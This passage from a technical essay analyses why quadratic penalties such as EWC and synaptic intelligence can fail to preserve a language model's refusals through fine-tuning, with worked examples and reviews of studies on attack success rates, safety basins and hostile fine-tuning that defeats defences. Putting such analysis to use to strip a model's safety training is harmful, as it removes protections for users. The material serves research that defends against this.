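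Kunstner and colleagues were writing about optimisation, where the matrix rescales each training step. In EWC, a larger $\lambda$ would correct a uniform error, but this error is uneven. Suppose the model gives probability 0.99 to the right answer on one old example and 0.6 on another. In the one-weight model, their exact Fisher values are 0.0099 and 0.24, a ratio of about 24. Their empirical Fisher values are 0.0001 and 0.16, a ratio of 1,600. Weights used for the well-learned example lose most of their relative protection, and no choice of $\lambda$ restores it.

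Wiest shows that the empirical Fisher is the right choice if the aim is to keep each old example's loss from changing. For a weight change $\delta$, the first-order change in an example's loss is $g_n^\top \delta$, where $g_n$ is the gradient of that loss, and averaging the squares of these changes gives exactly the empirical Fisher penalty. This aim is flawed because an example with a tiny gradient now can still have a large loss after later training. Wiest's remedy divides out the size of each example's gradient with respect to the network's output, so that well-fitted examples count as much as the others. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, by 2.00 points over ordinary EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

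*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) proposes a cruder repair. It reverses the sign of the network's raw scores before computing the importance, which turns a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one with a large gradient. For a refusal probability of 0.99, the importance in the one-weight model rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. The true curvature is 0.0099, so the reversal is a heuristic for protecting confident predictions, not a better estimate of the Fisher. A heuristic of this kind may still be useful, because the exact Fisher also shrinks as the model grows more confident, though more slowly than the unreversed estimate.

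### Synaptic intelligence

Every version of the Fisher so far is a measurement at the end of the old task. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, proposed to measure importance during the old training instead. At each step $t$, multiply the slope of the loss for one weight, $g_i(t)$, by the distance that the weight moves, $\Delta\theta_i(t)$. The product approximates the change in loss due to that weight. Adding these up and flipping the sign gives the weight's credit for the fall in loss:

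$$\omega_i = -\sum_t g_i(t)\, \Delta\theta_i(t).$$

With exact gradients and very small steps, the credits of all the weights add up to the total fall in loss. SI then divides each credit by the square of the weight's net displacement over the task, $\Delta_i$, plus a small damping term $\xi$:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2 + \xi}.$$

The damping keeps the score finite for a weight that ends training at its initial value. During the new task, the penalty is $c \sum_i \Omega_i (\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$, where $c$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in EWC.

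SI divides the fall in loss attributed to a weight by the squared distance the weight moved, which gives the coefficient of a quadratic penalty. Suppose the loss for a single weight has curvature 4 and its minimum at 0, so that $L = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times \theta^2$. If training moves the weight from 3 to 0, the loss falls from 18 to 0, and the score without damping is $18 / 3^2 = 2$. This is half the curvature, which is the correct value because SI's penalty lacks the factor of one half in EWC's. With $c = 1$, the penalty is $2\theta^2$, which equals the old loss. The empirical Fisher would be zero at the same minimum because the loss has no slope there.

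The match is looser for real losses because the curvature changes during training. In the refusal model, suppose training raises the log-odds from 0 to 4. The loss falls by 0.675, and dividing by 16, the square of the change in log-odds, gives a score of 0.042. Half the curvature at the endpoint is only 0.009. SI measures the average steepness along the training path, which can differ a lot from the steepness around the anchor.

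Interactions between weights also keep SI's scores from matching the curvatures. For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + 0.1\,\theta_2)^2$ has curvature 1 in the first weight and 0.01 in the second. Gradient descent from (1.01, 0) moves the first weight by 1 and the second by 0.1. Their credits are 0.505 and 0.00505, and dividing these by the squared displacements gives both weights a score of 0.505. SI without damping therefore rates them as equally important, although their curvatures differ by a factor of 100.

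Even so, SI worked in the first experiments. Zenke and colleagues found that on ten shuffled-pixel MNIST tasks, it matched the published results for EWC and performed nearly as well as a network trained on all the tasks together.

### Why noise matters more than the path

Training code estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and SI uses the same batch both to move the weight and to estimate how much the move helped. If the true gradient is $g$ and the batch adds noise $\sigma$, a step with a learning rate of 1 receives a credit of $(g + \sigma)^2$, when it should on average receive $g^2$. Suppose the true gradient is 1 and the batch gives either 4 or −2 with equal chance. The average credit is then 10, ten times too high. With the same noise, a weight whose true gradient is zero would still receive a credit of 9 per step.

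Zenke and colleagues knew that noise inflated the scores and suggested a smaller $c$ to compensate. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found that the inflation was five to six times as large as the quantity SI was meant to measure. To separate the two, he built an unbiased version of SI, which evaluated each step with a second, independent batch, and a bias-only version, which kept only the noise.

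| Version of SI | Shuffled MNIST, 10 tasks (%) | Split CIFAR, 6 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| Bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| Unbiased | 96.3 | 72.5 |

Removing the noise made SI perform worse, and using the noise alone worked as well as the original method. So SI's success on these benchmarks does not come from tracking how much each weight contributed to reducing the loss, which was the motivation for the method.

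Benzing explains the result through Adam, the optimiser used in these experiments. Adam keeps a running average $v$ of each weight's squared gradients and divides every step by $\sqrt{v}$. The noisy credit for a step is therefore roughly a squared gradient divided by $\sqrt{v}$, which sums over training to about $v / \sqrt{v} = \sqrt{v}$. Since $v$ is a rough estimate of the diagonal Fisher, SI approximates the Fisher's square root. The correlation between SI and this square root was close to 1 on MNIST but weaker on later CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty from the earlier tasks disturbed the training path.

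Taking the square root of the Fisher values reduces the differences in estimated importance between weights. In the earlier two-weight example, the Fisher values were 10 and 0.01, a ratio of 1,000, while the ratio of their square roots is about 32. This increases the new task's loss only slightly. If we set the penalty strength so that the important weight still moves to 0.091, as it does under EWC, the unimportant one moves to 0.76 instead of 0.99, and the loss ends at 0.442 instead of 0.413. The two penalties also performed similarly in Benzing's experiments on Split CIFAR, with 73.1% accuracy for the Fisher and 73.5% for its square root.

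The dependence on noise makes SI sensitive to training settings unrelated to importance. Larger batches reduce the noise, and with 2,048 examples per batch SI's accuracy on Split CIFAR fell to 70.0%, while a version that used a direct estimate of the Fisher's square root stayed at 74.4%. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) notes that a weight's movement can also reflect other terms in the training objective or limits on the size of the gradient, while SI multiplies that movement by the gradient of the task loss alone.

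### Weights that safety training barely moved

In synaptic intelligence (SI), a reduction in loss counts toward a weight's importance only if it happens while SI is being recorded. A language model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and it presumably learns most of what it needs for that during pretraining. If a developer records SI only during safety training, weights that refusals depend on may score near zero because safety training hardly changed them. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

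Damping makes the problem worse. If training moves the same weight with curvature 4 only from 0.01 to 0, the loss falls by 0.0002, and without damping the score is still 2. With $\xi = 0.1$, which Zenke and colleagues used for shuffled MNIST, the score is 0.002. Fine-tuning often moves individual weights very little, so a damping value chosen for a small network trained from scratch could shrink most of the scores to almost zero.

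The noise may partly make up for this gap in SI, because SI assigns importance to a weight with noisy gradients even if the weight ends up where it started. But relying on this would be odd, and the effect weakens as batches grow. The Fisher has no such gap in principle, because it is computed on the finished model, regardless of which stage of training set each weight. Anyone with the weights and suitable prompts can also compute it later, while SI needs a record of the training run.

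### What the diagonal discards

SI's scores, like EWC's diagonal, leave out how weights act in combination. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, and that the Fisher matrix is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The full quadratic penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2)^2$, and the diagonal version is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2)$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes in the two weights. If one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the output stays the same and the full penalty is 0, but the diagonal penalty is 1. If both rise by 1, the full penalty is 2 and the diagonal penalty is still 1.

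The second error grows with the number of weights. If the output depends on the sum of 1,000 weights and each rises by 0.01, the sum rises by 10 and the full penalty is 50, but the diagonal penalty is 0.05, a thousand times less. Raising $\lambda$ a thousandfold would correct this case, but it would also heavily penalize harmless changes in which the weights offset each other. Coordinated changes are not rare, because gradient descent moves weights together whenever that helps the new task.

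Kronecker factoring recovers the interactions within each layer. The gradient for a weight is the product of the signal entering that weight and the slope of the loss at the unit it feeds. For a single training example, the layer's curvature matrix therefore splits into a small matrix for the inputs and a small matrix for the outputs. The method averages each small matrix over the data separately, as if the two were independent, and ignores interactions between layers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the full matrix has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. The two small matrices have 33.6 million in total, twice as many as the diagonal.

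In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter and colleagues trained a small network on 50 shuffled-pixel MNIST tasks in turn. With Kronecker factoring, it kept an average accuracy above 90%, almost as good as joint training on all the data. With the diagonal, no penalty strength they tried balanced old and new tasks as well. They also trained a network on five image datasets in sequence, ending with CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 85.4% with Kronecker factoring, 82.7% with the diagonal and 77.2% with SI. The gain was largest on the later, harder datasets, where the diagonal penalty had restricted the weights too much for the network to learn well. The gain was small on a simpler test with only two tasks.

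A rank-1 approximation keeps a single direction across the whole network. Wang and colleagues found that in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the gradients of different examples point in nearly the same direction. If $\mu$ is their average, the Fisher is close to a multiple of $\mu\mu^\top$, and the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\, c^* \left( \mu^\top \delta \right)^2, \qquad c^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[ (\mu^\top g)^2 \right]}{\lVert \mu \rVert^4}.$$

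In the two-weight example, $\mu$ is proportional to (1, 1) and the rank-1 version reproduces the full penalty exactly. It takes about as much storage as the diagonal, but it doesn't penalize any change at right angles to $\mu$.

The rank-1 penalty gave good results only in combination with replay. Wang and colleagues measured forgetting by how much the distance between generated and real images increased. On CIFAR-10, when the network also trained to match its predecessor's behaviour on replayed images, forgetting was 7.4 with the rank-1 penalty, 17.9 with the diagonal penalty and 16.6 with no penalty. Without replay, it was 77.4 with the rank-1 penalty and 74.4 with the diagonal.

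It is unclear whether a rank-1 penalty would suit a language model. The argument that the gradients line up depends on the noise-removal task, in which very noisy images need almost the same correction whatever they show. There is no obvious reason to expect prompts about explosives and prompts about tax fraud to share a gradient direction. The method also takes its direction from the average gradient, which is zero at an exact minimum of the old loss, so it works only where premise 1 fails at least slightly.

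## When an update leaves the region where the approximation holds

Kronecker factoring and the rank-1 penalty can describe the old task better than the diagonal does, but all three use the curvature at the anchor weights as if it stayed the same wherever training goes. Premise 4 is that the new task has a good solution close enough to the anchor for this to be roughly true. How close it must be depends on how fast the curvature changes.

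### The Taylor remainder

Taylor's theorem limits the size of the terms that the quadratic leaves out. For the KL divergence $D$ between the anchor model and a model whose weights have moved by $\delta$,

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F \delta + R, \qquad |R| \le \frac{M}{6} \lVert \delta \rVert^3.$$

Here $M$ is the largest third derivative of $D$ in any direction, at any point between the anchor and the new weights. A third derivative measures how fast the curvature changes, so if $M$ were zero, the quadratic would be exact at any distance. If the anchor is a minimum of the old task's loss, the same kind of bound holds for that loss, using its own third derivatives.

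Suppose the weights move a distance $r$ along a direction $u$ of length one. The quadratic predicts a divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2} r^2\, u^\top F u$, and dividing the largest possible remainder by this prediction gives the largest possible relative error:

$$\frac{M r}{3\, u^\top F u}.$$

The error therefore stays below 10% as long as $r$ is less than $0.3\, u^\top F u / M$. This distance varies with direction and is shortest where the Fisher is small but the curvature can rise quickly. EWC constrains the weights least where the Fisher is small, so they can move furthest in the directions where its approximation is likely to fail first.

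### A refusal with probability 0.9999

The model in the earlier example has a single weight, the log-odds of refusing a request (the refusal logit). At a logit of 9.21, the model refuses with probability 0.9999, and the Fisher information is $0.9999 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0001$. The table compares the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence with the true value for various changes in the logit.

| New logit | Refusal probability | Predicted cost | True KL divergence |
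|---|---|---|---|
| 8.21 | 0.9997 | 0.00005 | 0.00007 |
| 4.21 | 0.985 | 0.00125 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.69 |
| −9.21 | 0.0001 | 0.017 | 9.2 |

At the anchor, the third derivative is about as large as the Fisher itself, so the approximation reaches the 10% limit after the logit moves only 0.3. The true increase in loss is about 160 times the prediction by the time the model refuses half the time, and about 540 times the prediction when it almost always complies. The prediction is too low because the curvature at any logit equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the refusal probability at that logit, and this rises from 0.0001 at the anchor to 0.25 at a logit of 0. The earlier example made the approximation look more accurate because it started from a 50% refusal rate, where the third derivative is exactly zero.

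The Fisher protects a refusal less when the model is more confident in it. If the probability of refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the quadratic approximation predicts a 0.22 increase in loss, while the true increase is 0.37. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the predicted increase is only 0.10, while the true increase is 0.64. The longer fall should raise the predicted increase, but the Fisher shrinks much faster than the distance grows.

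A real network is less extreme, because many prompts share each weight and the Fisher averages over them. If 99 prompts have refusal probabilities of 0.9999 and one has 0.9, and the weight affects all their logits equally, that last prompt supplies about 90% of the weight's importance. Most of the protection for the other 99 refusals therefore comes from that one prompt. A language model can also put nearly all its probability on refusing but spread it over many phrasings. The Fisher on refusal prompts then won't vanish, but much of it may measure sensitivity to wording.

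### Why a growing penalty does not make up for it

The penalty may fail to prevent a large move even though it grows with the square of the distance. How fast it grows depends on a curvature measured at one point, which may be far too small or may have changed away from that point.

Suppose the new task pulls the refusal logit down with a steady slope of 0.01. If the penalty were the true KL divergence, its opposing slope would reach 0.01 once the refusal probability had fallen to about 0.99, and the logit would stop there. With $\lambda = 1$, the quadratic penalty's slope grows by only $0.0001$ for each unit the logit moves, so it does not balance the pull until the logit has moved by 100, long after the model has stopped refusing. Once the model reliably complies, the true divergence grows only linearly, so the quadratic eventually overtakes it, but only after the logit has moved by about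 20,000.

Raising $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem, because the size of the error differs between weights. A $\lambda$ of about 160 would give the right penalty for lowering the probability of refusal from 0.9999 to 0.5. For the refusal that starts at 0.9, the same $\lambda$ would make the penalty nearly a hundred times too large, and training on the new task could hardly change any weight that the refusal depends on.

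### Small Fisher values in trained networks

The empirical Fisher makes this worse. It is only 0.00000001 for the refusal with probability 0.9999. Wiest shows why: an example's contribution shrinks with the square of one minus the probability the model assigns to it.

*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports the penalty disappearing in this way. Computing the Fisher after convergence left the EWC penalty at about one ten-thousandth of the data loss, too small to have any effect. The study therefore computes the Fisher at the tenth pass through the data, when the gradients are still sizeable. This makes the penalty large enough to have an effect, but the importance weights then describe a half-trained model rather than the anchor.

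Liu and Chang's results give an idea of how much a model trained with EWC can forget when its predictions are confident. They trained an image classifier on 50 of 100 ImageNet categories and then on ten further tasks of five categories each, with no stored examples. Final accuracy over all the categories was 5.8% with ordinary EWC and 58.9% with their sign-reversal repair. On a sequence of four tasks combining images and text, the model lost 91% of its gains on the second task under ordinary EWC and 27% under the repaired version, while learning the new tasks about equally well in both cases. The baseline used the empirical Fisher, which is computed from observed labels, so part of the gap reflects that estimator's particular weakness.

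Guo and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, in each layer of language models, using harmful prompts with refusals as the target answers. Extra safety training reduced this eigenvalue roughly a hundredfold across most layers. Fine-tuning the resulting model on 100 harmless examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one component of the last layer. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the corresponding eigenvalue for those questions by a factor of only 1.2.

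These changes partly reflect the model's confidence. In the one-weight model, the empirical Fisher falls by a factor of 100 when the probability of not refusing falls by a factor of 10, and it rises by a factor of 11.2 when that probability rises by a factor of 3.3. But a loss of confidence alone should raise the gradients in every layer, and the curvature in the middle layers kept falling, so the shape of the loss landscape seems to have changed too. Either way, importance weights measured after safety training would have been small, and those for the last layer would soon have been out of date.

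### One large step and many small ones

The gradient of the EWC penalty is zero at the anchor, so the first fine-tuning step is the same with or without EWC. If the learning rate is high enough, that step alone can move the weights outside the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate. The penalty affects only later steps, and it still uses the curvature estimated at the anchor.

A high learning rate also limits how strong the penalty can be. In plain gradient descent, if the penalty on a weight has curvature $\lambda F_i$ and the learning rate exceeds $2/(\lambda F_i)$, the weight overshoots its anchor by more at each step. With $\lambda = 160$ and a Fisher value of 10, that limit is 0.00125. A penalty strong enough to protect weights with tiny Fisher values can therefore make training unstable for weights with large ones.

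Small steps avoid both of these problems but can add up to the same displacement, and EWC's error depends on the total distance from the anchor, however small each step is. In the LoRA experiments of Guo and colleagues, training on 100 examples took about 20 steps and training on 5,000 took nearly 800. For a Qwen model that had received 256 extra safety examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.1% after the short run and 21.2% after the long one. They attribute the difference to accumulated drift. The larger dataset is also more varied, and neither run used a quadratic penalty, so the result is evidence that small steps accumulate but does not test EWC.

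A provider could measure the Fisher again during fine-tuning. In the one-weight model, it would be 144 times its original value by the time the logit had dropped to 4.21, which would strengthen the penalty before most of the damage occurred. But this requires keeping some of the old prompts, which EWC is meant to avoid. The anchor also has to stay at the original weights. If it moves each time the Fisher is updated, the penalty no longer counts the earlier drift.

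### How curvature can bend training towards sensitive weights

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can drift into directions that matter to safety even if it starts out avoiding them. Many small steps might therefore do harm even if the early ones don't point in such a direction.

They begin with the reason for expecting harmless data to be safe. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random step of length $\eta$ raises the divergence by $\eta^2\, \mathrm{Tr}(F) / 2n$ on average, where $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the Fisher's diagonal. If a few directions hold nearly all the curvature and $n$ is in the billions, this is almost nothing. But fine-tuning does not move at random, and Springer and colleagues prove their result under three conditions on the anchor and the new task:

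1. Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions contain almost all of the safety Fisher's curvature.
2. Initial orthogonality: the gradient of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in those sensitive directions at the start.
3. Curvature coupling: the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them.

To state the third condition, write $g$ for the fine-tuning gradient at the anchor, $H_B$ for the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss there, and $P$ for the projection that keeps only the sensitive directions. The condition is that

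$$\lVert F^{1/2} P H_B\, g \rVert \ge \gamma$$

for some positive number $\gamma$. Training with very small steps follows a smooth path, and for short training times $t$ (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps) that path is

$$\theta(t) - \theta^*_A = -t\, g + \frac{t^2}{2} H_B\, g + O(t^3).$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions because the update starts out nearly orthogonal to them. Curvature coupling gives the second term a component in those directions, so movement along them grows as $t^2$. The safety loss is quadratic in that movement, so the loss grows as $t^4$.

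Two weights are enough to see the effect. Let both start at 0, let only the first matter to safety, with a Fisher value of 10, and let the new task's loss be

$$L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - \theta_2)^2.$$

At the start the gradient is $(0, -1)$, so only the second weight moves. Once it does, the new task's gradient pushes the first weight in the same direction. After a short time $t$, the second weight is at about $t$ and the first at about $t^2/2$, which raises the safety loss by about $1.25\, t^4$. Doubling the training time multiplies this increase by almost 16.

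### Checking the theorem

In their main text, Springer and colleagues state that the safety loss is proportional to $\gamma^2 t^4$ times the smallest curvature among the sensitive directions. The curvature factor should be removed because $\gamma$ already contains the Fisher information. Their appendix correctly derives $\gamma^2 t^4$ alone.

The proof has a more serious gap. It shows that the loss is at least the fourth-power term minus an error of order $t^3$. For short times, $t^3$ is much larger than $t^4$, so this lower bound can be negative and guarantee nothing.

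The fourth-power rate may still be correct. The KL divergence is zero at the anchor and never negative, so along a smooth path through the anchor its lowest power of $t$ must be even. If the starting direction has no Fisher curvature, the $t^2$ term vanishes, so the $t^3$ term must too, and growth begins at $t^4$ or later. But other $t^4$ terms can partly cancel the one that the theorem describes, so $\gamma$ alone does not determine how fast safety declines. If the starting direction has even slight curvature, the loss grows as $t^2$, which is faster near the anchor.

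The theorem also assumes training on the fine-tuning loss alone, without the EWC penalty that pulls the weights back along the directions the drift enters. Adding the penalty to the two-weight example changes the end of training much more than the beginning. The pull on the first weight is proportional to its displacement, which is of order $t^2$, so it changes the path only at order $t^3$. The fourth-power growth therefore starts the same way with or without EWC.

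The penalty then limits the drift. With $\lambda = 1$, the first weight settles at $1/21 \approx 0.048$ and the safety loss rises by 0.011, compared with 5.0 without a penalty. Curvature coupling alone therefore doesn't make EWC fail. If the Fisher at the anchor had been 0.1 and the curvature further out were 10, the first weight would settle at 0.83 and the safety loss would rise by about 3.5. So the drift that Springer and colleagues describe threatens EWC mainly when the importance weights are too low. It more directly threatens projection defences that identify the sensitive directions once and remove only those from the gradient.

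In June 2026, a group including some of the researchers behind the February paper restated the argument more cautiously. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), whose title does not match its listed abstract, presents the three conditions as sufficient for safety to degrade and concludes that fixed first-order protection "can fail". The February paper had called the degradation "structurally inevitable" under the same conditions. The more cautious version is easier to defend because nobody has shown that ordinary fine-tuning usually meets all three conditions.

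### Testing the overlap with sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small safety-trained models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. To check low-rank sensitivity, they computed Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers and found that the eigenvalues fell off steeply. Some of that drop is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. Guo and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using 100 examples each of refusals and science questions. The top direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science.

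For the main test, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model. They compressed each component's weight change to 4,096 numbers by random projection, then computed $\delta^\top F \delta$ with the compressed Fisher. This score is the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, apart from the compression and a factor of one half, and it doesn't use EWC's diagonal approximation of the Fisher. The experiment tests whether curvature at the anchor can be used to identify which fine-tuned models have become unsafe.

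A language model judged the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
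| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trainable, the overlap scores for the financial, medical and openly harmful data were clearly higher than those for the three harmless datasets. The exception was the selected Alpaca set, 100 ordinary-looking examples that earlier researchers had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training LLaMA on these examples did about as much damage as training it on the bad medical advice, but their overlap scores were hard to distinguish from those of the harmless datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca examples is the cause. A quadratic that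 underestimates the damage away from the anchor would produce the same pattern, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

With LoRA, the overlap score was not clearly related to harmfulness on either model. Springer and colleagues think LoRA may add new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make the old Fisher unreliable, or that a first-order score misses the coupling. Two LoRA results also contradict their statement that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness. After training on dialogue summaries or mathematics, the LLaMA model scored 1.10, about the same as before.

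Most of the successes are cases where the theory is hardly needed. Training a model to give dangerous medical advice probably works against its safety training from the first step, so curvature doesn't need to redirect the updates. Springer and colleagues measured neither the initial orthogonality of the gradients nor the coupling $\gamma$, which they say currently takes too much computation. They also calculated the overlap from the finished weights, so the score can flag a dangerous model only after training, though before anyone tests its answers.

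An experiment by Guo and colleagues gives some indirect support to the idea that a safe starting direction is not enough. They fine-tuned their Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to a harmful gradient. The attack success rate reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Curvature coupling could explain the high rate, but so could a learning rate high enough to do damage in almost any direction.

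### Whether the landscape keeps its shape

Other measurements seem to support a fixed approximation. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that the loss landscape for harmful content keeps its structure after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential regions of the weights but does not erase it.

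Their first measurement compares the loss on each example before and after fine-tuning. Across three models, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.99 for harmful examples and between −0.47 and 0.86 for specialised data such as code and medical questions. They then moved the weights of the original and the fine-tuned Llama model along two directions, over a 20 by 20 grid, and compared how the loss curved. The structure differed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for ordinary instructions.

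Premise 4 would look much safer if the curvature around the fine-tuned model were the same as at the anchor, but the structural measure can't establish that. It is one minus a correlation, so it ignores overall scale. If fine-tuning had made every part of the landscape eleven times as steep, the difference would still have been 0%. The result is therefore compatible with the sharp rise in curvature that Guo and colleagues found in the last layer, and with the one-weight model, where growing curvature causes the damage. The grid also covered only small patches around the two models, using 32 examples, and not the path between them.

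The loss in these measurements is also a poor guide to refusals. It measures how improbable harmful text is under the model. Its average for the Llama model barely changed, from 8.54 to 8.09, while the share of harmful answers to a separate set of requests rose from 1.4% to 25.5% after LoRA training.

Bach and colleagues' repair method uses the quadratic approximation better than EWC does, because it measures curvature at the model's current, fine-tuned weights and makes only a small update. The update raises the loss on harmful examples while limiting damage to the new task. This reduced the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0%. Unlike EWC, the method needs harmful examples. The repair was also incomplete. When the researchers began the model's answer with four tokens that were not a refusal, it continued with harmful content 63.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% for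 the original model.

### How far a model can move and still refuse

Peng and colleagues introduced the term "safety basin" in 2024 for the region around a model's weights in which it stays safe despite small changes. Researchers measure its extent by shifting the weights in random directions and recording the attack success rate at each distance. Bach and colleagues summarised such tests on Qwen2.5-7B in a score that rises with the range over which the model stays safe. The score was 21.1 after ordinary LoRA training and 56.1 after their repair, so two fine-tuned versions of the same model can stay safe over very different ranges.

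Kim and colleagues added random noise to all of a model's weights and found that safety disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, while usefulness declined only slowly. This is consistent with the argument that random steps are harmless, because that argument applies to steps of a fixed length. In a model with seven billion weights, noise of 0.004 on each one adds up to a total distance of about 330.

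They also describe the loss surface for harmful prompts as narrow and steep, but Guo and colleagues found that safety training makes the curvature small. Both can be true if the basin has a flat floor and steep walls. In the one-weight model, the refusal probability stays above 0.99 while the logit falls from 9.21 to 4.6, then drops to 0.5 as the logit falls to 0. Measuring the curvature on the floor therefore gives almost no information about where the wall begins.

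Among the models Kim and colleagues fine-tuned, those farther from their original weights tended to have a higher attack success rate (ASR). Distance doesn't fully explain this, since their runs on the ORCA instructions left the ASR at or near zero. Still, the pattern fits their main result that gentler training settings preserve more refusals. With a lower learning rate, longer training even reduced the ASR from 15.6% to 8.6%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety must get steadily worse as training continues.

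Averaging the weights during training worked even better. After each step, Kim and colleagues blended the new weights with a running average that began at the original model. This lowered the attack success rate on Dolly to 2.7% with almost no loss of usefulness. Weighting the running average more heavily cut the rate to zero, but the model learned the new task much less well. Merging the fine-tuned model with the original in equal parts also brought the rate below 3%.

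A plain quadratic penalty, with equal stiffness for every weight, did much worse in the same comparison. The attack success rate (ASR) was 14.4% on Dolly and 18.5% on Alpaca, compared with 16.0% and 18.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, and usefulness fell on both. A stronger penalty might have preserved more refusals while further reducing performance on the new task. The result shows that adding a pull towards the old weights does not guarantee that the model stays inside the basin, though it does not test EWC, which would have given the weights different stiffnesses.

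Methods that work at one training setting often fail at another. Besides LoRA, Guo and colleagues tried an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss. On the Qwen model with 256 extra safety examples, it held the attack success rate to 18.7% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, compared with 72.4% for ordinary training, but the rate rose to 52.1% after 5,000 examples. Earlier, in 2024, Qi and colleagues retested defences meant to protect open-weight models from hostile fine-tuning and found that modest changes to the training setup could defeat them. A provider can fix the learning rate and number of steps for its own customers, which keeps their training close to the conditions under which it tested a penalty, but it can't control how people train downloaded weights.

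## Directions the importance estimate treats as free

A quadratic penalty can fail even close to the anchor if premise 3 is false and the importance weights miss something that matters to the old task. Overestimating a parameter's importance only wastes some of the room for new learning. Underestimating it is more serious, because training on the new task moves parameters furthest where the penalty is small.

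### Damage per unit of penalty

To measure such errors, divide the damage that a weight change does by the penalty that it incurs. Let the damage be the KL divergence $D(\delta)$, averaged over all the inputs that the old task ought to cover, and let $\hat F_i$ be the estimated importance of weight $i$. Then the damage per unit of penalty is

$$\rho(\delta) = \frac{D(\delta)}{\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \hat F_i\, \delta_i^2}.$$

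If the importance weights were right and the quadratic were exact, $\rho$ would be 1 in every direction. In the earlier examples, $\rho$ was about 540 for the refusal that turned into near-certain compliance and 1,000 for the thousand weights that moved together. A larger $\lambda$ can compensate for a finite $\rho$ in any one direction.

No value of $\lambda$ can make up for an importance estimate that is wrongly zero. Suppose the old task's loss is lowest when a weight is 0, the new task's loss is lowest when it is 1, and both losses have a curvature of 1. With the correct importance and $\lambda = 1$, the weight stops at 0.5 and the old task's loss rises by 0.125. If the estimate is 0.01, the weight moves to 0.99 and the old task's loss rises by 0.49, but raising $\lambda$ to 100 restores the correct result. If the estimate is 0, the penalty is zero for any $\lambda$, so the weight moves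 to 1 and the old task's loss rises by 0.5.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries cannot by itself make a harmful change to a weight look free. Every Fisher matrix satisfies $F_{ij}^2 \le F_{ii} F_{jj}$, so a weight with a true zero on the diagonal has zeros in its whole row and column. To second order, changing that weight has no effect, alone or in combination with other weights. Changing a weight whose estimated importance is zero can therefore do damage only through higher-order terms, or if the sample of old data produced a zero where the true value is positive.

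Keeping the full matrix doesn't necessarily help. A Fisher matrix estimated from 100 gradients puts no penalty on movement at right angles to all of them, so in a model with eight billion weights it leaves all but at most 100 dimensions free. The diagonal computed from the same gradients is cruder, but it penalizes changes to every weight that affects at least one of the sampled answers.

### Random steps and chosen steps

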